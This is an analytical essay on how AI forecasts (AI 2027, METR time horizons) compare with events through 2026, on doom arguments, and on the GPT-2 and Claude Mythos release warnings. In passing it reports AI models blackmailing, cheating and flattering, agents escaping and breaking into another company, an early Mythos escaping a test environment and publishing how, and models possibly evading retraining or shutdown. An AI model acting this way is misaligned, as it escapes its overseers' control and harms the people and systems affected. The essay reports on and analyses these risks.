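The forecast relied heavily on a measure from METR called the time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, or 80% of the time in a stricter version. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues extended this trend to a horizon they thought would be long enough for a superhuman programmer, then allowed for AI speeding up the research itself. In the scenario, AI makes AI software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026, and the speed-up grows from there.

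The forecast date depends a good deal on the endpoint, the horizon AI needs to automate coding, which was a guess. In April 2026 Kokotajlo cut his estimate of it from three years of human work to one. If AI's horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. In the version of the model that gave the earliest dates, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. titotal objected that there was little evidence for such a curve and that it dominated the result. The arithmetic supports the second point. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less, infinitely many doublings fit into 50 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the goal is ten doublings away, the accelerating curve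 reaches it in 33 months, compared with 50 months at a constant rate. If today's time horizon were about a thousand times shorter, the goal would be twenty doublings away. The wait would then grow to 100 months at a constant rate but only to 44 on the accelerating curve, because that forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Lifland and his co-authors conceded much of this. Lifland had never fully trusted the model, which gave a date of December 2028 for superhuman coding when his own median was 2030, and he later said he was glad to have allowed for its mistakes. They also found an error in a graph they had shared. Time horizons in 2025 grew at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the mistaken curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows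 what time horizon would amount to automated coding and that disagreements about the curve can lead to "vastly different predictions".

They now prefer a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the amount by which the speed-up exceeds 1. That amount has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. This method is much easier to follow, but its inputs are still uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the date by almost two years.

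### The score so far

Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded their own forecast in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real leaders were within two months of each other.

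The estimated pace depends on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged by category. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. By August 2026, with more data, the authors put the pace at 70 to 90%. They thought the scenario was faster than their own median forecasts, so they should have expected a score somewhat below 100%.

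The predictions for 2026 have had mixed results.

| Subject | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Largely automated in early 2026 | "Very on-point", by the authors' own grading |
| Top AI company's annualised revenue | $38 billion in September, $55 billion by the end of the year | About $65 billion in September |
| Top AI company's valuation | $2.5 trillion by the end of the year | About $1 trillion in the spring, close to the scenario's path |
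| 80% time horizon | About three working weeks by the end of the year | On course in October for about six hours |
| Chinese AI projects | Merged in mid-2026 | Not merged by August |
| Security at the top company | Good enough to stop criminal gangs and insiders by mid-2026 | Not achieved, in the authors' view |

The time horizon looks like a clear miss, although the measure has become unreliable for the best models. Three working weeks is 120 hours, 20 times six hours, and at one doubling every four months that gap amounts to well over a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, noted that METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models, so its estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

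In the authors' February grading, AI 2027 scored only 17% on the most important item, how much AI speeds up AI research. The blog Second Thoughts used this to argue that the 65% figure made the forecast look better than it was, since it came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that they had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before a METR trial found that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. They said the speed-up had since grown about as quickly as they expected, but from a lower base. This is a reasonable defence of their trend, but it also means they were wrong about what AI could do when they published.

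In November 2026 the same item moved sharply the other way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of work inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times.

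Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, so the scenario was more accurate than the model on this point.

There are good reasons to treat this result cautiously. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration falls from about 2 to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. In that case, AI's contribution would be about 1.3 rather than 1.7. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking the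 finding that has changed the forecast most.

### Revisions in both directions

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later during 2025 but earlier again in 2026, although critics sometimes accuse people who predict AI breakthroughs of always moving the date back. The table gives their median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The April figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

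| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In November the latest update reported that all its authors thought an even harder milestone, an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They called for an industry-wide pause.

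Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but Lifland's dates moved by more than two years in three months, mainly because of one partly redacted report. Either he gave too little weight to fast progress in August or he overreacted in November, and nobody can yet tell which. In August he also gave an 80% chance that the automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070, a range so wide that almost no outcome in his lifetime could discredit the forecast.

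### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who co-founded a charity that encourages people to work on risks from AI, compared a wider range of forecasts with events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and someone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

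Some of the errors were large. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they reached $100 billion by July. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

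Even one *AI 2027* author underestimated how soon AI would make important discoveries. A sceptical post, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicted that at the end of 2027 AI would still be unable to make important scientific breakthroughs, except by accident. The author replied that he disagreed with the post about jokes, and perhaps about clever prose, but that the rest of the prediction was more likely than not to be right. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics.

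AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to contradict Todd. By August 2026 it had settled five predictions, and four had failed because they were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But five is a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the most prominent predictions, whose makers tend to be bolder than people who fill in surveys. The average forecast probably underestimated the speed of AI progress, while the most famous ones overestimated it.

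Todd also notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. People underestimated AI's capabilities far more than its economic effects.

### Being right about capability and being right about danger

The race ending has not been tested. Its catastrophe is set in 2030 and depends on an AI more capable than any that existed in 2026, with hidden aims that nobody manages to correct. Good forecasts of revenue and coding are not direct evidence of whether such an AI would have such aims. A forecaster can predict a technology correctly and still be wrong about the disaster, much as Paul Ehrlich correctly expected the population to grow but wrongly expected mass famines.

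In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario that ran to 2026. He and his colleagues credit it with predicting models that reason step by step, export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. But he also expected AI propaganda to do serious damage, and has since acknowledged that it has been less effective than he feared.

The errors in *AI 2027* follow a similar pattern. *AI 2027* was most accurate on coding and revenue, and less accurate on China, company security and public attention to AI. Its authors call the last of these their biggest error, though they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it. All three depend on how people and institutions respond to AI, which also largely determines whether powerful AI causes a catastrophe. The errors don't consistently point towards more or less danger, since there is less of a race if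 China has not mobilised, while weak security makes theft and escape easier.

The accuracy of capability forecasts still indirectly affects estimates of the risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. Anyone who accepts those figures and now thinks rapid progress is more likely should raise their overall estimate, even if their view of how dangerous any particular AI would be has not changed.

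It also matters why someone gave a low estimate. In 2022, superforecasters rated extinction much less likely than experts did, and they have since underestimated AI progress more than experts did. They should now raise their 0.4% estimate if they gave it because they expected AI to remain weak for decades, but faster progress matters much less if their reason was that humanity is very hard to wipe out. Similarly, Gary Marcus called Eric Schmidt's prediction about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy", and Schmidt was right. This is a reason to trust Marcus less about what AI will be able to do, but hardly a reason to believe that AI will kill everyone by 2030, which he also calls fantasy.

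A commenter on Second Thoughts made the best objection to treating the scenario's accurate early predictions as support for its ending. The commenter argued that *AI 2027* contains two stories. In the first, things continue fairly normally until early 2027. In the second, AI leaps from doing well on benchmarks to taking over most office work. Accurate predictions in the first story don't confirm the second. METR's finding weakens this objection somewhat, because the second story is supposed to begin with a growing speed-up in AI research. The objection still has some force, since research could speed up for a while and then run short of chips, time for experiments or good judgement.

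### Whether anything would count against the warnings

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Barnett and colleagues, criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rather than *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training gives AI strange aims, which it will pursue at our expense once it is powerful enough. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no testable predictions about the weaker AI we have now, which is a more serious fault in a theory than being wrong. If a model is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies trained it to seem friendly. One could likewise suspect a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, but nobody would take that seriously without some evidence of a plot.

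The complaint is a serious objection to the book's central claim. Yudkowsky and Soares treat blackmail, cheating and flattery by AI models as support for their theory, but treat friendly behaviour as almost no evidence. Misbehaviour can support the theory only if good behaviour would count against it. Suppose someone gives the theory a 50% chance, and thinks serious misbehaviour is 80% likely if the theory is true and 40% likely if it is false. Seeing misbehaviour should then raise their estimate to 67%, and seeing good behaviour should lower it to 25%. Barnett and colleagues add that the misbehaviour on the book's list looks human rather than alien. That is fair, but an AI's motives can be worrying whether or not they are alien.

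One commenter on the essay replied that some dangers follow from logic and may not appear until AI is very capable, and that critics dismiss researchers' demonstrations as artificial. This is partly right, because a theory can be true even if nobody can test it yet. But people who hold such a theory should admit that they have little evidence for it, which makes near-certainty very hard to justify.

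Yudkowsky and Soares have made at least one prediction that events can contradict. They expected the public to get used to incidents like those of 2026, and so far it has not. The charge plainly fails against *AI 2027*, whose authors published dates and figures, graded them and changed their forecasts. But they have said much less about what would change their minds about the catastrophe itself.

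Barnett and colleagues' predictions should be tested the same way. They expect developers to make AI safer by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them, as happened with cars and planes. They also thought the most plausible future risks had precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating to earn rewards. The incidents of 2026 mostly fit that description. But developers can fix only the problems they find, so if they took longer to discover misbehaviour, that would count against Barnett and colleagues' optimism.

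Both sides could agree in advance on what would change their estimates. These would be reasonable candidates:

| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misbehaviour in ordinary use | More common in more capable models | Rarer, including in tests the models can't recognise |
| What agents take for themselves | Money, access or computing power that no task requires | Only what the task requires |
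| Attempts to correct a model | A model secretly evades retraining or shutdown | The strongest models comply even when it means failing the task |
| The speed of AI research | It keeps accelerating as people drop out of the work | It stalls for lack of chips, experiments or judgement |
| Trials in which someone plants a hidden aim for auditors to find | Auditors often miss it | Auditors reliably find it |

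Trials of auditors are especially useful because they show how much a finding of no problems should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden aim, and auditors who never raise a false alarm find nothing. The chance falls to about 1% if those auditors catch nine in ten planted aims, but only to about 5% if they catch half. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because an aim that arose by accident in training may be harder to find than one that a researcher planted.

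## GPT-2 and Claude Mythos: withheld models and the charge of self-interest

When a company says it has built a model too dangerous to release, most people can't test the model to check the claim, and the company usually hopes to sell it, or a less dangerous version, later. OpenAI gave such a warning about GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic gave one about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Critics accused both companies of advertising.

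### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and it could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English. But it made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half of its attempts were acceptable.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI therefore released only a version 8% of the size of the full model.

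The warning was modest. OpenAI wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It mainly hoped to allow time for a discussion about what AI researchers should publish. The announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people now attribute to OpenAI. Wired ran a similar phrase in its headline, "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public". But OpenAI had helped to create the excitement. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator?*, it had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their stories came out together.

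Many researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, a prominent one, accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. Zachary Lipton (2019), another machine learning researcher, thought OpenAI's staff could well have been alarmed by the fake articles, since they often talked about AI falling into the wrong hands, but he added that the company had a habit of using its blog to get immature work into the news. His best objection was that withholding GPT-2 would achieve little, because he would have expected a similar advance from any of dozens of laboratories within a month or two. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* reports that people who worked on AI policy were kinder. They were glad that someone had begun to think about publishing risky research, even if this model was not very risky.

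OpenAI released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model in November. By then several people had reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part. One, Connor Leahy, planned to publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but changed his mind after talking to the company. Another, Vanya Cohen, published a copy. He told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model mostly slowed people working on defences, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for detecting the fake text they produced.

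The delay did produce some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as they did articles from the *New York Times*. OpenAI reported in its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the version it had already released. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadism and other causes. OpenAI had also built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but did not consider it good enough to use alone. If GPT-2 wrote 1% of the posts on a website and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of human posts, about five out of six flagged posts would be human. Out of 10,000 posts, it would flag 95 by GPT-2 and 495 by people.

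But OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse". The experiments had shown that people could use GPT-2 for the things OpenAI feared, though hardly anyone seemed to want to. The absence of visible harm is better evidence here than it usually is after a precaution, because OpenAI then released the full model for anyone to download in November 2019, and no known flood of GPT-2 propaganda followed.

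The warning about GPT-2 itself was therefore mostly a false alarm. But OpenAI's decision to withhold it was defensible given the evidence in February 2019. Nobody had yet measured how convincing its text was, and a nine-month wait for a model limited enough to write about underwater fires did very little harm. The alarmism was mainly in the press coverage, which OpenAI had courted. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019, comparing the episode to the financial markets, where one can be right about what will happen and badly wrong about when. By 2024, anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

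### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic's warning was about hacking. *Project Glasswing*, published on 7 April 2026, announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them better than all but the most skilled people. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. Anthropic also said that it did not plan to make the model generally available.

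Instead, Anthropic gave the model, through Project Glasswing, to organisations that could use it to repair their software before attackers had anything similar. They included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 others that maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

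Anthropic offered far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. Mythos had found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. It had found another in FFmpeg, a program for handling video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The developers had repaired both. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the flaw's description. The hash doesn't reveal the flaw, but it lets anyone check later that Anthropic had described it by the date the hash was published.

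Outsiders could also test some of the claims. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a person about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the test did not show whether Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

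The fullest review is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. The group combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seemed just as good and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI explained that some of those comparisons used an early, weaker version of Mythos, and others used tests that were too easy to separate the two models. On harder tests, the version that Anthropic's partners received was clearly ahead of GPT-5.5.

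The evidence about finding flaws was much less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities made public was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it, or about 3.6 times the average, in May. But Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and people searching 3.6 times as hard with an older model might have found nearly as many. AISLE, a start-up, reported that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software that earlier AI tools had already searched, tried Mythos, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved mainly at judging which ones were real and serious.

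It is also unclear how much safer the project made anyone, because finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. Anthropic's first update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 22 May that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that the hard part was now to verify, report and repair them.

A backlog of repairs is a fair criticism of Glasswing as a repair programme, but it is a weak argument against Anthropic's warning. The next person with a capable model could exploit any serious flaw that remains unrepaired, which is the risk Anthropic described.

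Given what people knew in April, the warning was justified. Anthropic somewhat overstated it by announcing a leap in both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and the claim about exploiting them has held up much better. But a real jump in writing exploits was reason enough to give defenders a head start of a few months. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose video on Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was less sure. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he put himself at "50/50".

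### How GPT-2 affected the reception of Mythos

By 2026 sceptics often cited GPT-2 as an example of AI hype. The day after the Mythos announcement, the Hacker News user surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 article about GPT-2 under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, and a commenter asked for a compilation of all such moments. In July, when OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped, the news site AInauten summarised an article that cited GPT-2 to suggest that OpenAI might profit from the story. OpenAI may well have profited, but its agents had in fact broken into another company.

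Marcus made the comparison most sharply in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*. He noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who all went on to found Anthropic, had co-written the GPT-2 announcement. In his view they had been using the same tactic for seven years: "scare, hype, release". In June, two months after calling Mythos too dangerous to release, Anthropic had put a model of the same class on sale.

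The two warnings share authors, which is a good reason not to treat them as independent. This doesn't show that the second was false or insincere, since people who honestly worry about misuse would also tend to repeat themselves. The timing is also less damning than Marcus suggests, because Anthropic had written in April that it hoped eventually to release models like Mythos once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the public version, Claude Fable 5, came with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, while a version with fewer restrictions went only to a small group of defenders. But Axios also noted that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Customers had to trust that the new ones were good enough,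 at a time when Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to think so.

OpenAI had itself helped to make its caution over GPT-2 look foolish. In early 2025 it published an account of its approach to safety that used GPT-2 as an example of caution out of proportion to a system's apparent power. OpenAI attributed that caution to an old belief that very powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later left OpenAI, objected that nobody had based the decision on that belief. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes his worry that OpenAI was creating a burden of proof "where concerns are alarmist" unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

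Brundage was right to worry about the lesson people would draw from GPT-2, even if one disputes his account of the history. GPT-2 shows that this group can be years early, so a listener in April 2026 should have asked for better evidence. Anthropic had it, since developers had repaired real flaws and a government body had run its own tests. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Simon Willison, a software developer, who accepted that calling a model too dangerous "is a great way to build buzz" but expected the caution to be warranted this time. Someone who dismissed the warning about Mythos purely because of GPT-2 would have ignored the best-supported warning an AI company had yet given.

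### The case against the companies

The suspicion that AI companies warn of catastrophe for their own benefit comes in three versions, and some are more plausible than others.

The first is that a model's danger helps sell it. A model that can break into any computer is obviously good with computers, and a company that wants its own code checked may pay for that, whereas nobody buys a cigarette because it causes cancer. Marcus observes that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the Mythos announcement. Glasswing was also a good way to win customers. Once the free credits ran out, partners could keep using Mythos at $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens.

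This version of the charge can explain almost anything. Anthropic also disclosed that an early version of Mythos had escaped from a secured test environment and posted details of how it did so on public websites. A cynic can call that disclosure an advertisement for the model's skill, but could also have called silence a cover-up. A critic who makes the charge ought to say what an honest company with a dangerous model would have done differently. One reasonable answer is that it would have let sceptical outsiders test the model straight away. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who suspected the report was overhyped, partly because people could not evaluate the model for themselves. Anthropic did give the model to the AI Security Institute and to dozens of organisations, though it chose most of them.

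The second version is that companies talk about the end of the world to distract politicians from the harm their products do now. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the best case for it on behalf of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates harm from automated decisions. Tobacco companies defended themselves by asking for more research, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of disaster. AI companies play it up, and Kayser-Bril thinks they do so because talk of a future catastrophe makes discrimination and deepfakes look small. It also lets the companies claim that only they can handle what they have built.

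His evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on large models, but none of them stopped developing their own. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, a law that threatened their profits. By September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the extinction statement and, moments later, praising the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Within months she was pushing to weaken the act.

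This is consistent with a strategy, but also with executives who were frightened and unwilling to stop alone, and with a politician who wanted less regulation for ordinary economic reasons. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting and thinks the companies more likely noticed that the story worked. His comparison with tobacco is also a problem for his argument, because if warning that one's product might kill everybody is an effective way to avoid regulation, it is odd that no earlier industry tried it. Survey experiments have also found that headlines about catastrophe don't make the public less worried about present harms.

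The third version, regulatory capture, has had the most powerful backers. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was replying to Clark, who had written that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Amodei rejected the charge, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

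Sacks's argument has a sound economic core. Suppose a law requires tests that cost $20 million per model. Testing one model would take 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, and 10% for a rival that earns $200 million. The larger company might welcome the law despite having to obey it. A 2025 paper in the journal *AI & Society*, summarised by Longterm Wiki, argues that AI safety rules are especially vulnerable to this kind of abuse.

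Anthropic has since asked for much more regulation, using its own product as the main argument for a law that would govern its competitors. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models matter to national security. He called for compulsory outside testing of large models and for a government power to block their release, and promised substantial money to support the proposal.

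But the law would apply to Anthropic first. The proposed tests would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most start-ups, as California's two bills had exempted small companies. The firms with the most to lose are mid-sized ones that could train a frontier model but could not easily pay for the tests. Amodei also asked for safeguards against political favouritism, and if they failed, Anthropic could be an early victim, given its history with the Trump administration.

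Restricting access to dangerous models raises the same worry, even when no law is involved. Glasswing gave some of the world's richest companies months of access to a model that their smaller competitors could not use. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* accepts that a serious reckoning with AI's dangers is necessary but warns about the long-term effects of the response. That is a reason to watch who gets access, even if the warning about the model was entirely true.

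Sacks partly changed his mind in April 2026 after looking at the evidence, though he still distrusted Anthropic. Daily AI Bites quotes him saying on his podcast that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, but that the warning about hacking was "more on the real side".

### Alexander's reply and what it leaves standing

In October 2026 Alexander called all three versions "clearly false". He argued first that experts without a stake in the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Others risked or gave up money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI could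 have cost him $2 million in shares, and Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

His second argument is that the leaders were worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei was debating the danger in 2013. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and that he hoped to get them to cooperate. The adviser he hired to work on this suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Amodei was arguing for something his employer saw as bad for business. The adviser recalls that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

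Alexander's evidence shows that the companies did not invent the fear. Amodei was already worried in 2013, and it is hard to believe that his concern then was meant to advertise a product he would launch thirteen years later.

But a sincere belief can also be profitable, and Alexander's two arguments don't rule that out. Even a company whose beliefs about its model are true chooses which of them to publicize, how prominently, and when. We can't tell from Amodei's views in 2013 whether the Mythos announcement exaggerated the model's skill at finding flaws, though Epoch AI's review suggests it did a little.

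Investment may also determine which people warning about AI become famous, without anyone scheming. Suppose a hundred people are frightened of AI, and ten of them conclude that the best response is to build it carefully themselves. Investors will fund those ten but not the other ninety. A few years later, several of the most famous people warning about AI will run AI companies, and their opinions will be the same as when they started. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, Sam Altman said AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* treats the remark as evidence that such warnings were as much a sales tactic as a prediction. The remark fits Alexander's view equally well, since Altman made it before OpenAI had a product.

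### The interests of people who deny the risk

The same questions about motive apply to people who call the warnings alarmist.

Lee (2025) points out in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Sacks was a venture capitalist as well as an official. Investors in start-ups tend to do better without state regulation, and in his post Sacks complained about harm to start-ups. Yann LeCun, the best-known scientist among the sceptics, runs a company that Alexander values at $3 billion. He dismissed the danger for years before he founded it, though for much of that time he worked for Meta, which was also building AI. Kayser-Bril does not sell AI, but he works for an organisation that exists to expose present harms and could lose attention if people focus on future ones. The sceptics also have independent allies, such as Melanie Mitchell and Gary Marcus, just as the people who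 warn do. On both sides, then, the leading figures have interests, but there is little sign that those interests created their opinions.

OpenAI is the most instructive case because it has both raised alarms and played them down. In 2019, when it was a small laboratory that wanted attention, it emphasised the danger of GPT-2. In 2025 it was selling AI to hundreds of millions of people and described that earlier caution as excessive. In April 2026, after someone attacked Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that some of the conversation about AI's dangers was "not necessarily responsible" and that the industry needed to explain the benefits better. By September the company was warning again. Each time, it had some new evidence, but its message also suited its circumstances. Anyone who discounted the 2019 warning because OpenAI gained from it should discount the 2025 reassurance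 for the same reason.

### How far an interested warning should move a listener

A listener can roughly estimate how much to discount a self-interested speaker's warning by comparing how likely the speaker was to give it if the danger is real with how likely he was to give it if it isn't. The ratio of these two probabilities determines how much the warning should change the listener's belief in the danger.

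Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a new model is dangerous. The developer profits from alarm, so it would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it were not. A warning is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so hearing one raises the odds to 1.5 to 4, or a 27% chance. The other rows also start from 20%, and their figures are invented too.

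| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the model is dangerous | Chance of hearing it if it is not | New estimate of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that profits from alarm gives a warning | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| The same company gives no warning | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| An independent expert gives a warning | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| A company that profits from calm says the model is safe | 80% | 95% | 17% |

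A warning from a company that profits by giving it is weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate that the model is dangerous. Such a warning would be a sign of safety, as many people take it to be, only if the company were more likely to give it when the model was harmless. This is possible, because a company with a dangerous model might keep quiet for fear of regulators. If the company would warn 40% of the time when the model was dangerous and 60% of the time when it was harmless, a warning should lower the estimate to 14%. But anyone who argues this way has to believe that companies hide their worst dangers, which is not reassuring.

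The chance of a warning when there is no danger has to include honest mistakes as well as lies. An employee who gives up a fortune to speak out is very unlikely to be lying for money, but he may still be wrong, and so may the independent expert. If 40% of independent experts would sincerely raise the alarm over a harmless model, the ratio in the third row falls from 8 to 2, and the estimate after the warning falls from 67% to 33%.

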